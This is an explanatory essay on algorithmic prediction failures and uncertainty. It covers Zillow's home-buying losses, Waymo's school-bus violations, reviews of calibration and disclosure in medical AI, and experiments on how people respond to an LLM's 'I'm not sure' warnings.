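Zillow runs the most visited property website in the United States, and in 2018 it began buying homes through its Zillow Offers service. *Flip Flop* (Kiger, 2021) describes how these "iBuyers" (instant buyers) work. An owner answers a few questions online, an algorithm estimates what the home is worth, and the company makes a cash offer about a day later. If the owner accepts, the company makes light repairs and quickly resells the home.

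To make money, the company must offer less than the expected resale price minus the costs of repairs, ownership and sale. If its forecast is $20,000 too high, its offer will be too. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, told investors that the business depended on predicting prices three to six months ahead (Fortune, 2021).

Owners know things about their homes that are missing from the algorithm's data, such as a noisy street or a neglected garden next door. They refuse an average offer if their home is better than it looks and accept it if it is worse, which economists call adverse selection. Amit Seru, a Stanford economist whom Kiger interviewed, compares this to the used-car market, where buyers who can't tell good cars from "lemons" end up with too many lemons.

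It can turn an unbiased forecast into a loss. Suppose three equally large groups of homes look the same to an algorithm but will resell for $270,000, $300,000 and $330,000. The algorithm predicts $300,000 for all of them, which is exactly right on average. Owners know their home's true value and accept any offer of at least 97% of it, because a quick sale is worth the other 3% to them.

The company offers $294,000. If everyone accepted, it would make $6,000 per home before costs. But the owners of the best homes want at least $320,100 and refuse. The homes it buys resell for $285,000 on average, so it loses $9,000 per home.

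| True resale values | Offer | Homes bought | Average resale price | Profit per home before costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $270,000, $300,000, $330,000 | $294,000 | two thirds | $285,000 | −$9,000 |
| $270,000, $300,000, $330,000 | $285,000 | one third | $270,000 | −$15,000 |
| $270,000, $300,000, $330,000 | $265,000 | one third | $270,000 | $5,000 |
| $291,000, $300,000, $309,000 | $294,000 | two thirds | $295,500 | $1,500 |

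Testing the algorithm on all home sales would not reveal the problem, because its errors average zero there and an interval of plus or minus $30,000 contains every price. Testing it on the homes the company bought would show that those forecasts were $15,000 too high on average. Lowering the offer to $285,000, the average resale price of those homes, would make the middle group refuse too, and the loss would grow. The company makes a profit only if it offers so little that it buys just the worst homes, or if its forecasts are more accurate, as in the last row.

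The housing data are consistent with this account. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2022), in *Why is Intermediating Houses So Difficult?*, found that iBuyers mostly bought in markets where homes sold easily and automated valuations had small errors. They resold homes for about 5% more than they paid, which leaves little room for overpaying. A Columbia Business School article by Tomasz Piskorski, a co-author of the paper, reports that a valuation error just above 5% can be enough to attract owners of overpriced homes and make an iBuyer's market share collapse. Zhang, Lu and Gui, in *iBuyer vs Agent*, attribute part of the problem to quick offers relying on what sellers report about their own homes.

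### Zillow's loss in 2021

Zillow announced on 2 November 2021 that it would close the service. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had bought them in the third quarter for more than it now expected to get (Zillow Group, 2021). It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to buy. The two losses could total as much as $569 million, or about $30,000 per home in its inventory according to Kiger. This is about 8% of the roughly $387,000 average price of the homes it sold that quarter.

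The division that included Zillow Offers lost $422 million before tax in the third quarter, a figure that includes running costs as well as the write-down. Piskorski puts the losses from the whole venture at nearly $900 million.

On the earnings call, Zillow Group (2021) said that it had aimed to stay within 2% of breaking even on each home and had tested this plan on historical data. In the second quarter it made 5.8%, and for the fourth it expected to lose 5% to 7%. By the company's own account, its forecasts had been wrong in both directions "by much more than we modeled as possible", so it had misjudged its uncertainty as well as the prices.

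Chance errors on single homes can't explain a miss of that size. Michigan Public (2021) reports that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter. If its errors had been independent and typically 10% per home, their average over that many homes would have been about 0.1%. For the average to be off by 5% or more, most of the errors must have been in the same direction.

Accounts of the cause differ. Zillow blamed unpredictable prices after the pandemic had first frozen the market and then driven prices up at a record rate. It had earlier blamed a labour shortage, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reports that it soon became clear the company had misread the market and overpaid. The labour shortage and the misreading could both be partly to blame, because a home that waits months for repairs sells longer after its price was forecast. The market also appears to have cooled. In what seems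 to have been Zillow's main price range, annual growth in the number of homes sold fell from 48% in May to about 3%, according to Bank of America figures in a second article by Fortune (2021).

Seru puts more of the blame on Zillow's decisions. He says the company entered the market late, bought unusual homes that its algorithm could not value well, and offered more for standard homes than its model predicted they were worth. If so, a more accurate model would not have prevented all of the loss, because some of it came from ignoring the forecast.

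Adverse selection can't be the whole explanation, because it makes a company overpay, while in the second quarter Zillow made more than it had planned. Market-wide price changes can explain errors in both directions. The study by Buchak and colleagues shows why the business was fragile, but it covers 2013 to 2018, so it can't show how much adverse selection contributed to the losses of 2021. Separating the causes would require the model's estimate, the offer and the sale price for each home.

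### Robotaxis and school buses

A recent case began with a change in how Waymo's driverless taxis predicted what others would do. In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children. In autumn 2025, the taxis repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past while the lights were still flashing.

Waymo identified the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The cars had long been able to move out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. An update released in August changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new method, the software sometimes concluded that the waiting car was blocking the bus, so the car drove on. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

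By mid-November it had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles. According to the report, the main change was that getting out of the way no longer took priority over staying stopped for a school bus. Such a rule can prevent the dangerous action even if the prediction is still wrong.

But a letter from the Austin school district in NHTSA's file lists 19 violations, five of them after Waymo had told the district that the updates were in place. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency began to examine in November 2026 whether the remedy had been adequate, since most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update.

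At least one later violation had a different immediate cause. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus on 12 January 2026 and sent a remote worker the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The system had properly referred an uncertain case to a human, but the worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. These findings are preliminary, and the agency has not yet determined the probable cause.

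### How often such failures happen

These cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because they became known through their consequences. If the woman in Tempe had crossed a few seconds earlier, the software could have made the same wrong predictions and nobody would have investigated them. Estimating a rate from the 50,000 earlier trips on that route would require a count of how often the software mispredicted a pedestrian's path.

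Zillow's failure does not show how often algorithmic home buying fails. Redfin also closed its home-buying service, in 2022, but Seru reports that both Redfin and Opendoor made modest gross profits in the years before 2019.

More numbers are available for the school bus incidents, but not enough to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo says that its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week across the country, more safely than people do. It also praises the Austin school district for reducing violations by human drivers, which had been above 10,000 a year. In the January incident, five other vehicles passed the same bus. But human drivers make far more trips in Austin than Waymo's cars do. A fair comparison would need the number of times each group met a stopped school bus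 there, and Waymo's statement gives neither figure.

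## Surveys of practice and experiments with users

A confidence score can prevent errors only if it is reasonably accurate and someone acts on it. Reviews of published models and approved medical devices show how often developers check the accuracy of their scores and publish the results. Experiments with users show what people do when an answer comes with a warning.

### How often developers check their models

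Most of the counts come from medicine, where reviewers collect every study they can find on a topic and apply the same checklist to each. They usually check whether the developers assessed calibration and whether anyone tested the model on outside data, such as patients from another hospital.

Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, looked for models already in clinical use that predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient will develop sepsis. They screened 1,872 articles from 2010 to the beginning of 2024 and found 37 eligible ones, which described 56 models. Developers had assessed calibration for 18 of the models (32%), and researchers had tested 15 (27%) on outside data. Going by the review's list of models, only 3 of the 56 had both checks.

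The review includes only models described in published articles, so it can't show how common these checks are for commercial tools that hospitals use without publishing anything about them.

Reviews of single conditions report very different shares. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) covered 167 models from articles published by November 2021. Three reviews from 2026 cover sepsis after abdominal surgery (*Before Sepsis Strikes*), age-related muscle loss (*Exploring Artificial Intelligence Models for the Detection and Prediction of Sarcopenia*), and frailty in people with diabetes (*Characterization of Models for Identifying Physical and Cognitive Frailty in Older Adults*).

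| Topic | Sample | Assessed calibration | Tested on outside data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models in clinical use | 56 models | 32% | 27% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 167 models | 9% | 8% |
| Sepsis after abdominal surgery | 45 studies | 20% | 33% |
| Age-related muscle loss | 28 studies | 36% | not given |
| Frailty with diabetes | 24 studies | 83% | 17% |

The 33% for sepsis also includes tests on later patients from the same hospital. The frailty studies are the exception on calibration, possibly because most of their models were logistic regressions, whose calibration medical statisticians have long checked. But few frailty researchers tested a model on outside data. In *Machine learning models for identifying prediabetes*, 1 study in 26 did.

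Testing on outside data matters because internal results don't show which models will perform as well elsewhere. According to *Before Sepsis Strikes*, one model's AUROC fell from 0.78 on internal data to 0.60 on outside data, while another's fell only from 0.738 to 0.730.

In the suicide models, a large error can go unnoticed without a calibration check. Suicide and self-harm are rare, so some developers balance their training data by repeating cases with the outcome or dropping cases without it. Seyedsalehi and colleagues found that developers had done this for 41 models, and had then adjusted the predicted risks back to the real frequency for only one. Suppose 1% of patients harm themselves, and a developer balances the data so that half do. This multiplies the odds of self-harm by 99, so a patient with a true risk of 1% gets a prediction of 50%, and one with a true risk of 5% gets 84%.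 The ranking of patients by risk stays the same, so the AUROC doesn't change, but a calibration check would expose the error.

It is hard to tell whether practice has improved. Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models*, screened a random tenth of nearly 25,000 articles from 2018 and 2019 and found 152 machine learning studies that qualified. Only 15 (10%) evaluated performance properly, which the reviewers took to include both ranking and calibration. Another 91 (60%) gave too little information to judge. Newer reviews mostly report higher percentages, but they record only whether a study assessed calibration at all, which is a less demanding standard.

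Other omissions make failures harder to notice once a model is in use. *Methodological and reporting quality of machine learning studies on cancer* found that none of the studies it reviewed gave the information needed to detect a later change in the data, and 93% did not discuss the consequences of errors. A hospital needs to know those consequences to decide which cases a doctor should check. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* found that none of the machine learning studies reported how stable their model's performance was.

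### What approved medical devices disclose

A company that sells a medical device in the United States usually needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which publishes a summary of the evidence. For *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) read the summaries for all 691 AI devices the agency had listed by July 2023. About three quarters of the devices were for radiology.

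Only 24% of the summaries gave the device's sensitivity (the share of patients with a condition whom it detects), and 6% gave an AUROC. Fewer than half gave the number of patients in the test, and 4.5% described who those patients were. Algorithm errors, such as false negatives, were listed as a risk in 4%.

Newer summaries are only somewhat better. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 168 devices authorized in 2024. Fewer than a fifth had complete figures for sensitivity and specificity (the share of patients without the condition that a device correctly identifies as not having it), and race or ethnicity was reported for 15.5%. By December 2025 the total had reached 1,357 devices, of which three had been tested on patient outcomes, according to the census *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

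Disclosure is also poor elsewhere. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* examined 20 tests of approved products in Japan and found that 16 reported only the number of cases and nothing about the patients. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* gave the public documentation of 14 medical AI products between 6% and 61% of the possible points.

These shares don't show how many devices are untested, since a regulator may have seen results that the public summary leaves out. But a hospital choosing a product, or a doctor who wants to know when to doubt it, has only the public documents.

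Reports of harm don't fill this gap. Lin and colleagues found 489 reports to the FDA about 36 of the devices, and 458 of those reports concerned malfunctions. Staff notice when a scanner won't start, but if software confidently clears a scan that contains a tumour, the scan looks like any other. Doctors who find the tumour a year later may never connect it with the software. Forty devices were recalled, typically for problems such as flipped images, lost data or faulty hardware. Low sensitivity was given as the example problem for only one device.

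### Uncertainty about the wrong quantity

Even when researchers report an uncertainty estimate, it may not measure what readers want to know. Trivedi and Nord (2025), in *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification*, complain that scientists often compute uncertainty for one thing and use it to support a claim about another, a problem they call "construct drift".

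One of their examples is molecular property prediction, where researchers often report the disagreement within a deep ensemble as epistemic uncertainty but rarely test whether it matches the actual errors. Another is a measuring instrument that always reads slightly too high. Physicists call this a systematic error and keep it separate from random variation, but machine learning models often treat it as random noise. Even a valid interval can mislead if someone uses it for the wrong purpose. A conformal interval for the mass of a galaxy cluster may have the right coverage, but it combines several sources of error and can't show which ones a better telescope would reduce.

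Trivedi and Nord recommend that researchers state what they are estimating, what decision the estimate should support, which kind of uncertainty they use, and what justifies it. For a battery, these could be the time of failure, a maintenance schedule, a conformal interval, and the interval's guaranteed average coverage.

Their position paper uses selected examples, mostly from the physical sciences, so it can't show how common the problem is. The experiments with known answers support the complaint, since much of the ensembles' own bias showed up in their estimates of noise in the data.

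Researchers also rarely test whether the intended readers understand an uncertainty estimate. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*, a 2026 review of models for signals such as heart and brain recordings, found 14 papers whose uncertainty estimates were meant for people to read. None thoroughly studied how the presentation affects readers. One translated its estimates into phrases such as "Consider" and "Cannot rule out", but nobody knows how doctors interpret these phrases.

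### Can readers tell right answers from wrong ones?

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people in the United States, recruited online, to estimate the chance that a language model's answers were right. Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations. GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

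The researchers also calculated each model's confidence from its token probabilities, which participants didn't see. This confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The participants' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than guessing, and usually overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

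The researchers then tried to convey the model's confidence in words. They had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and showed these versions to 179 of the participants. The wording strongly affected their estimates. When it matched the model's confidence, the estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But the researchers had varied the wording independently of confidence and afterwards selected the responses in which the two matched, so no participant used a system that always matched its wording to its confidence.

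Matching did not increase the share of multiple-choice questions that participants answered correctly. They chose the model's answer in 82% of cases. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time.

Keeping a model's answer despite a warning that it may be wrong makes sense for people who know little about the subject and can't look anything up. Suppose the model's answer to a question with four options has only a 30% chance of being right. The other three options then average about 23% each, so someone with no other information has the best chance of being right by keeping the model's answer, even though it is probably wrong. A warning improves the decision only if the person can check the answer, ask someone else or decline to act.

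### The effect of "I'm not sure"

For *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 online workers in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot, with links to sources. The researchers had chosen the questions so that four of Copilot's eight answers were wrong. One of these three groups saw the plain answers. For the other two, half of the answers began with a warning, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but…") and in general terms for the other ("It's not clear, but…").

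The table gives the share of questions that participants answered correctly, as estimated by the paper's statistical models. (The last column comes from a separate model, so it is not exactly the average of the other two.)

| Group | AI answer right | AI answer wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 65% | 74% |
| Plain AI answers | 89% | 33% | 64% |
| General warnings | 89% | 40% | 68% |
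| First-person warnings | 90% | 48% | 73% |

First-person warnings raised the share of correct decisions by 9 percentage points compared with plain answers. General warnings had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance. People without AI did about as well as those with first-person warnings, mainly because they searched the internet for 93% of their answers, compared with 19% in the group with plain answers.

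The researchers had assigned the warnings at random to right and wrong answers, so the warnings contained no information, but they still helped. Participants trusted an AI that was wrong half the time, so almost anything that made them more careful was likely to help. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a warning, people in the first-person group got 44% of the questions right, compared with 33% in the group with plain answers. The groups had only about 100 people each and the researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it is weak evidence that the warnings made people more careful in general.

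These results depend heavily on the AI's accuracy. If people reacted the same way to a more accurate AI, the table implies that plain answers would be better than no AI once about 75% of them were right. With first-person warnings, the threshold would be about 58%. Many current models answer well over 75% of ordinary questions correctly, so the experiment doesn't show that people are generally better off without AI.

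The exact wording of an answer's introduction also affects how often people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on the answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". All the percentages the paper lists are multiples of 4, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

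Kim and colleagues' participants, by contrast, still gave the same answer as the AI 73% of the time after a first-person warning. Some would have reached that answer anyway, since people without AI gave it 58% of the time. The AI also followed the warning with a fluent explanation and a list of sources, which may have weakened the warning's effect.

### Does showing uncertainty prevent silent failures?

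Showing users a model's confidence score can help them catch errors with low scores, which they would otherwise have no way of noticing. It does not warn them of silent failures, which by definition have high scores.

Model B from the first section is a rough example. Out of 1,000 answers, it makes 8 errors at 99% confidence and 92 at 54%. If the software hides the confidence, users have no reason to question any of the 100 errors. Suppose instead that the software puts a warning on the 200 answers with low confidence, and that users respond as in Kim and colleagues' first-person group. After a warning, those participants were right on 52% of the questions the AI got wrong and 89% of those it got right. About 44 of the 92 flagged errors would then remain, and users would replace about 12 right answers with wrong ones. With the 8 silent failures, the total would be about 64 errors instead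 of 100.

Showing model A's confidence would not help users, because it is 90% for every answer. Warnings based on a bad score could draw attention away from the real errors. One participant in the first-person group wrote, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time." People who come to rely on warnings may check answers without warnings less, which would make silent failures more dangerous. Kim and colleagues' results show no sign of this, but participants had little reason to rely on the warnings, because they saw only eight questions and the warnings were random.

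Warnings also have drawbacks. In the group with general warnings, people spent 2.2 minutes on questions with a warning and 1.8 minutes on the others. When the AI was right, a general warning reduced the share of correct decisions from 95% to 83%. First-person warnings reduced it by only three or four percentage points, but they made people less willing to use the system again. That reluctance is reasonable if the system is often wrong, but a company that wants people to keep using its product has a motive to leave such warnings out.

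Other ways of showing uncertainty may work better than phrases. Kim and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people did better at answering questions and at judging whether a text was positive or negative when they saw a system's confidence as a number. In a 2023 experiment by Prabhudesai and colleagues, a chart that showed the range of likely values as dots made people slow down and think more analytically when estimating house prices.

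### From online participants to professionals

Both main experiments used questions that most participants could not answer from their own knowledge. A radiologist who sees "not sure" next to a scan can use their training to re-examine it, so a warning may improve a professional's decisions more than it did in these experiments. Steyvers and colleagues found no clear benefit for participants who rated their own knowledge of a subject above 50%, but a high self-rating in high school physics is very different from ten years of medical practice.

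Kim and colleagues note that even experts often misinterpret numbers and charts that express uncertainty, and cite a 2005 study of researchers who misunderstood confidence intervals and error bars.

Kim and colleagues' participants were probably also more careful than ordinary users. The researchers first sought workers with a qualification for good past work, and their checks for bots and inattention excluded 252 of the 656 people who finished. The participants had about 20 minutes for eight questions, and no patient depended on their answers. A nurse may see many alerts in one shift and have little time for each. The University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts because nurses complained about them, a reaction that an experiment with a single short session can't reproduce.
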